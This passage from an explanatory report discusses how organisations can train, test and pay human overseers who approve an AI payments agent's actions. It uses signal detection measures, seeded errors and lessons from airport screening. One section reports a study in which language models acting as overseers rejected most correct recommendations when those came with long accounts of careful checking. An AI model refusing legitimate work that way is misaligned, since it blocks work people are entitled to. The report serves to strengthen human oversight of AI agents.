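where p is the share of payments that are wrong and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of payments that are wrong | Best threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% |

The overseer distinguishes good payments from bad ones equally well in all three rows. The hit rate falls because a slightly suspicious payment is probably fine when nearly all payments are fine, so the overseer approves it.

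The costs are rarely equal, however. If a misdirected payment costs 49 times as much as a delayed one, the best threshold for an agent that is wrong 2 per cent of the time goes back down to 1. Among 1,000 payments, the overseer would then stop about 17 of the 20 wrong ones and about 156 good ones. Few companies would tolerate so many rejections, but a quick search of the payment records for each of those 173 payments might well be acceptable. It is therefore better to teach overseers to respond to mild suspicion with another check than with a refusal.

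A practice set with errors in every second case can therefore lead trainees to expect errors too often. Back at work, they may raise too many false alarms, or stop looking for errors after seeing 30 good payments in a row. Their practice scores will probably also overstate the share of errors they will catch on the job.

But a realistic set is impractical. If 2 per cent of cases contain errors, 100 cases chosen at random would include two errors on average and have a 13 per cent chance of including none. To include 20 errors, the trainer would need about 1,000 cases, or 50 hours of work at three minutes per case.

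A sensible compromise is to start with errors in about half the cases, while trainees learn what the errors look like, and then make them steadily less common. Later sessions should include long runs of correct work, and the trainer shouldn't reveal how many errors there are. Bahner and colleagues' study gives some reason to expect the effect of training to last through such a run, since most of the students who had experienced missed alarms noticed the first miss, which came after nine correct alarms. But that miss came within 100 minutes, and an overseer may have to wait weeks for an error.

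Overseers should make some checks whether or not they suspect an error. For example, an overseer could search for duplicates by supplier and amount before every payment over $1,000, even after a month without finding one. The course can give trainees practice in keeping this up when the checks rarely find anything. Seeding errors in live work can then give overseers more errors to find than the real ones alone.

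### What carries over from medicine and aviation

Agent overseers face much the same problem as the physicians and students in these experiments. They receive a plausible recommendation from a system that is usually right, and finding an error takes more effort than accepting the answer. The findings that people often follow wrong advice and that general warnings help little probably apply to overseers too, though the exact percentages will probably differ.

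In the flight simulation, the gauges and map were always correct and always visible. In the life-support simulation, the researchers knew exactly which readings would confirm or disprove each diagnosis. An agent's overseer may have to work out which record to consult, and an outsider may have written that record. This makes checking harder, so instructions that worked in a simulator may help less in office work.

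The medical cases are closer to an overseer's work in some ways, because physicians need domain expertise to judge them. But a physician in Qazi and colleagues' trial had six written cases, each with one set of recommendations, while an overseer may have to find one bad assumption in a trace with hundreds of steps. A course for overseers therefore has to teach them where to look as well as how to judge what they find.

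Expertise is likely to matter in both settings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. Still, they are a good reason to be wary of replacing years of experience with a short course, or of exempting experts from practice.

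The life-support aid could fail in two main ways, and practice with one did not help students with the other. Agents can fail in many more ways, and these change with updates, so training on one version may not prepare overseers for the next. The experiments also tested people soon after training, mostly on the same day, so they provide little evidence on whether someone who learns to catch duplicate invoices by searching by amount will still do so months later.

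## Measuring whether overseers catch errors

An overseer who did well on a course may still miss errors six months later, and the organisation may not find out until a supplier complains. IMDA suggests two indicators for auditing overseers, response time and override rate (the share of agent actions that an overseer rejects or changes). Both are easy to record, but neither shows whether the overseer catches errors.

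### Override rate and response time

According to IMDA, a low override rate may signal rubber-stamping, and a short response time may signal automation bias or fatigue.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments rejected | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Correct payments rejected | 5 of 980 | 18 of 980 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Hit rate | 75% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 0.5% | 1.8% |

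Both overseers rejected 20 payments, so their override rates are identical. Overseer A stopped most of the wrong payments, while overseer B let 18 of them through and delayed 18 good ones.

The override rate is more useful when it is very low and the organisation knows roughly how often the agent is wrong. If 20 payments in 1,000 are wrong and an overseer rejects only five, the hit rate can't be above 25 per cent. But the override rate also falls when the agent improves, even if the overseer is no less careful.

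Response time has a similar use. Nobody can read a 7,000-word log in ten seconds, so an approval that fast suggests the overseer didn't read it all. Less extreme times are hard to interpret. An accountant may recognise a duplicate invoice immediately, while someone else may spend five minutes looking at an obsolete tax code without noticing anything wrong.

IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find "outlier" overseers, whose decisions differ greatly from the norm. This is a reasonable way to choose whom to check, but if nine out of ten overseers approve everything, the outlier is the one reviewing the agent's work properly.

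### Hit rate, false alarm rate and d′

Signal detection theory combines the hit rate and the false alarm rate in a sensitivity index called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well someone can tell wrong actions from right ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

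- For overseer A, d′ = 0.67 − (−2.57), or about 3.2.
- For overseer B, d′ = −1.28 − (−2.09), or about 0.8.

Someone who rejects payments at random has a d′ of 0, however many they reject.

The index is useful because a hit rate can change without any change in skill. In the earlier model of rare errors, for example, the overseer's d′ stayed at 2, and only the amount of evidence they wanted before rejecting a payment changed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this distinction to people who work with AI, and argues that a system's recommendation can change how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient, and therefore which errors the analyst makes.

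A high hit rate can also be misleading if the overseer rejects correct work too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models, acting as overseers, check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Some recommendations broke one requirement, and the screen always showed a review that revealed the problem. Together, the models caught at least 99.3 per cent of these errors. But the most affected model wrongly rejected up to 96 per cent of correct recommendations when they came with a longer account of how carefully the assistant had checked them, compared with 58 per cent without such an account.

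The two most advanced models barely changed, and the experiment didn't include human overseers, who may react differently. But judged by hit rate alone, a model that rejected nearly everything would have looked like an excellent overseer.

Chen and colleagues also found that 98 per cent of correct rejections named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. Organisations should ask human overseers for their reasons too, because an overseer can be right by luck, for example by rejecting a payment because the amount "looks high" when the real problem is the account number.

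The formula for d′ doesn't work for a perfect score, because z(100%) is infinite. A common solution is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases with an error, and to adjust the false alarms in the same way. An overseer who caught 20 errors out of 20 would then have a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6 per cent. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones.

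None of these measures accounts for how much harm an error causes. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An overseer who catches 15 wrong payments of $50 and misses one of $50,000 has a good hit rate but hasn't protected the company very well. Results for the most harmful errors are therefore worth reporting separately.

### Testing an overseer before live work

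Before giving someone authority over real payments, an organisation can test them on cases they haven't seen in training. A test might include 40 wrong actions and 160 right ones. At three minutes per case it would take ten hours, spread over several days.

A candidate who catches 30 of the 40 errors and rejects eight of the 160 correct actions has a hit rate of 75 per cent, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a d′ of about 2.3. The hit rate will probably fall at work, where errors are rarer. A better guide to whether the candidate can recognise an error is d′, although fatigue and boredom may lower d′ too.

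The organisation should also try out the test, for example by giving it to an experienced specialist and a colleague who doesn't know the work. If the colleague does just as well, the cases probably contain clues that real errors don't.

### Seeding errors in live work

Once the overseer starts work, false alarms are fairly easy to count, because somebody usually investigates a rejected payment. Missed errors are much harder to find. Overseer A approved 980 payments, five of them wrong, so a specialist would have to recheck about 200 approvals, on average, to find one miss. It is more practical to plant errors in the work and count how many the overseer catches.

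Airports do this with threat image projection, which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Software adds an image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. If it did, the screener inspects the X-ray again without the added item; otherwise, staff examine the bag.

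The same method could work for the payments agent:

1. The software holds one of the agent's payment requests and makes a copy.
2. It puts an error in the copy, such as a supplier's old bank details, and shows the copy to the overseer.
3. It records the overseer's decision and reveals that the request was a test.
4. It shows the original request for an ordinary decision.

The copy should exist only in the review software, with no connection to the bank, so that approving it cannot move money. The test also has to end before the overseer acts elsewhere. An overseer who suspects fraud may phone the supplier or ask a colleague to freeze an account, so the software should reveal the test as soon as they put the payment on hold. Organisations shouldn't seed errors where even a short delay could be dangerous.

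Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, suggest combining two sources of seeded errors. An organisation can alter an AI system's output to create as many errors as it needs, but these may not resemble the system's natural mistakes. It can also reuse mistakes that people have already found and corrected, which are realistic by definition but may be too few.

Airports have had trouble keeping their tests realistic. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought that about a third of the test images looked unrealistic or showed traces of editing. In interviews for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners also described weapons placed where they were so easy to find that no terrorist would put them there. A similarly unrealistic test in an office would be a payment of exactly $1,000,000 to an unknown supplier.

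Overseers should know that the organisation seeds errors, but not when it does so. People who discover secret tests may start to treat every odd request as a trick by management. The screeners whom Buser and colleagues studied knew about the monitoring.

### How many seeded errors are enough

An overseer who catches 12 of 20 seeded errors has a measured hit rate of 60 per cent, but that result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 39 to 78 per cent. Catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50 to 69 per cent. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many cases.

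A test with 20 errors can distinguish overseer A, who probably catches between 53 and 89 per cent of errors, from overseer B, who probably catches between 3 and 30 per cent. But if someone catches 12 of 20 errors before a course and 15 of 20 after it, the difference is too small to show that they have improved.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million test images that 728 screeners had seen over four years to find out how reliably the scores separated better screeners from worse ones. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people and the rest from chance. About 100 images per screener were enough to reach 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90 per cent. If the test is too easy, everyone does well and the scores can't separate them.

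They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested. The standard formula for predicting how reliability rises with test length, which fitted their data, implies that a test needs about 170 images to reach 0.8 and 390 to reach 0.9.

The time needed to collect 100 seeded errors depends on the workload. If 2 per cent of cases are seeded, an overseer who handles 200 requests a day will see 100 seeded errors in 25 working days, but one who handles 20 a day will need 250, or about a year. By then the agent will probably have changed. A small organisation can combine several overseers' results to judge its review process, and use separate test sessions to judge individuals. It also needs to be cautious about results for each type of error, because 100 errors divided evenly among five types leaves only 20 of each.

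A test can give consistent scores without measuring the right skill, so Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on test images with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The image scores predicted the covert test results, which is encouraging, but the data come from one airport. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

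### Attention checks in a coding tool

*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Clover, an AI coding tool that suggests one line of code at a time while a student types. As an attention check, Clover occasionally seeds an error by suggesting a line that doesn't fit what the student is doing, such as one that reduces a counter that should go up. A student who accepts the line without immediately changing or deleting it fails the check.

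The researchers analysed data from 55 first-year students at Temple University in Philadelphia, who had up to an hour to solve one programming problem. They didn't tell the students about the checks in advance, and the university's ethics board approved this.

Students who more often accepted suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail more checks (correlation 0.73). Part of this is automatic, since someone who accepts nearly every suggestion will accept most of the bad ones too. Students who spent longer looking at suggestions tended to fail somewhat fewer checks, but that correlation was weak (−0.26) and could easily be chance in a group of this size, which is another reason not to rely on response time.

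Another weakness of the checks, shared by any score based only on hits, was that a student could pass them all by ignoring every suggestion. Students who passed more checks were only slightly more likely to solve the problem. Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single measure reliably captures whether students think critically about suggestions.

The participants were students accepting single lines of code, so the figures can't be applied to professionals who approve an agent's actions. But the study shows that a coding tool can run such checks during ordinary programming and compare the results with indicators companies already collect.

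### Why a good score can be misleading

Seeded errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. An overseer may catch 90 per cent of seeded duplicate payments and still miss every payment made under an expired contract, and the test won't reveal this if nobody seeded one. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, practice with one type of failure did little to help with another, so a good score on duplicates is weak evidence that an overseer will catch expired contracts. Organisations should add errors from complaints and audits as they come to light. They can also ask someone who didn't design the course to write some of the cases.

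Covert tests like the airport's would also help. With management's approval, an auditor could email the company a false invoice requesting payment to an account the company controls. The agent would process it like any other invoice, so the test would cover the agent and the overseer together.

Overseers may also learn to recognise the tests. Seeded payment requests might always arrive at the start of the hour, for instance, or lack an attachment that real ones have. To check for this, the organisation can show a few experienced people a mixture of real and seeded requests and ask them to pick out the seeded ones without investigating the payments. If they do much better than chance, the seeded requests need to look more like real ones. Using each case only once also helps, because overseers will warn each other about cases they have seen.

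Pressure to approve is harder to test, because nobody is waiting for a seeded payment and rejecting one is easy. In real work, the supplier may be threatening to stop deliveries and the overseer's manager may want the payment sent today. Under that pressure, an overseer who catches every seeded error may still approve a payment they should reject.

Passi and Singh warn that people in this position can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. An organisation can check for this problem by recording how often managers reverse an overseer's rejection and how often the overseer turns out to be right. It can also ask overseers, preferably anonymously, whether they have approved something they thought was wrong.

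### Paying overseers to stay alert

Careful checking takes effort, and overseers gain less from it as the agent improves. Suppose the company pays the overseer a $1 bonus for every payment that ends up correct. The agent is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and careful checking raises the share of errors the overseer catches from 10 to 75 per cent. The share of correct payments then rises from 98.2 to 99.5 per cent, which earns the overseer only 1.3 cents more per payment. An overseer who wants 50 cents per payment for the extra effort would need a bonus of more than $38. If the agent were wrong only 0.2 per cent of the time, the bonus would have to be about $385.

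Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a company might rationally respond by delaying a better system, accepting occasional failures without human checks, or even preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

Yin and colleagues proved mathematically that the problem affects any scheme that pays people only for the accuracy of the finished work. To sustain a given level of effort, the pay has to rise without limit as the AI system's error rate approaches zero. A better payment formula might slow the increase, but neither that nor random spot checks of ordinary work can stop it.

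Their solution is to pay a bonus for correctly handling seeded errors. In the payments example, if 2 per cent of requests contain seeded errors, a bonus of just over $38 for each one caught would make careful checking worthwhile. Because seeded errors are rare, this would cost an average of about 58 cents per request. The bonus wouldn't have to rise as the agent improved, because the organisation controls how many errors it seeds.

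An overseer who only approves or rejects could exploit this scheme by rejecting everything. Yin and colleagues avoid this by requiring workers to supply the correct answer to earn the bonus. An organisation can do something similar by paying only when the overseer identifies the actual error and deducting money for false alarms.

The theory assumes that people know the rules and weigh pay against effort. Yin and colleagues tried the scheme on survey and protein data and estimated that it would cut costs by 70 to 80 per cent, but their estimate relied on assumptions about how workers would respond to the bonuses. Real overseers may care more about their professional reputation than pay, or dislike being paid to catch tricks.

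Money may not be enough if people stop thinking. According to the HBS AI Institute, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who ran a field experiment with recruiters, warns that workers may mindlessly follow an AI system's recommendations when the system seems very good. Wharton recommends using systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the weak ones. An overseer who knows that the payments agent struggles with foreign invoices can spend most of their time on those.

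### What to do about a poor result

A low hit rate can have several causes, and retraining is the right response to only some of them.

| Result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer misses mainly one type of error | They don't know the error or how to check for it | Retrain them on that error, then test them with new cases |
| The overseer misses many types, even after retraining and with plenty of time | They lack domain expertise | Give those actions to a different overseer |
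| The overseer does well at first but worse later in the session or on busy days | They have too much to review | Give each person fewer cases and shorter sessions |
| Most of the team misses the same errors | The trace hides the problem, or people can't judge the action | Improve the display and restrict the agent until results improve |
| The overseer catches most errors but raises many false alarms | They reject whatever they can't confirm | Practise with correct cases and make the evidence easier to check |

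Labelling evidence clearly may reduce false alarms. In one version of Chen and colleagues' experiment, some of the customer reviews didn't say which restaurant they were about. According to the models' stated reasons, this contributed to about 60 per cent of the false alarms in that version. Adding the restaurant's name greatly reduced false alarms but didn't eliminate them. A human overseer might likewise reject fewer good payments if each bank record clearly showed which supplier it belonged to.

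Fatigue can set in quickly. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, described a study in which airport screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, slightly at first and then faster. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over time. The right limit for reading agent traces may be quite different, so organisations should set their own by comparing hit rates early and late in a session.

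Shorter sessions won't always be enough. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents write. An organisation whose reviewers can't keep up needs more overseers or less work from the agent.

A company should decide in advance how many errors it can accept. If the agent makes 1,000 payments a month and 20 are wrong, an overseer who catches 75 per cent of the errors misses five. If each costs $3,000, the monthly loss is $15,000. A company that can't afford this could lower the agent's payment limit or let the agent pay only suppliers whose bank details haven't changed.

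The score is also uncertain. An overseer who caught 12 of 20 seeded errors might have a true hit rate as low as 39 per cent, and would then let about 12 wrong payments through each month. If that would be disastrous, the company should restrict the agent immediately and relax the limits only if further tests give better results.

Decisions about a person's job require more evidence. The EU requires extra training for airport screeners who score below a set threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. According to Buser and colleagues, scores need a reliability of at least 0.8 even when the consequence is compulsory retraining. An informal half-hour of practice on a missed error takes little time and can follow one or two misses, but it would be unfair to remove someone from the role based on their results on 20 seeded errors.
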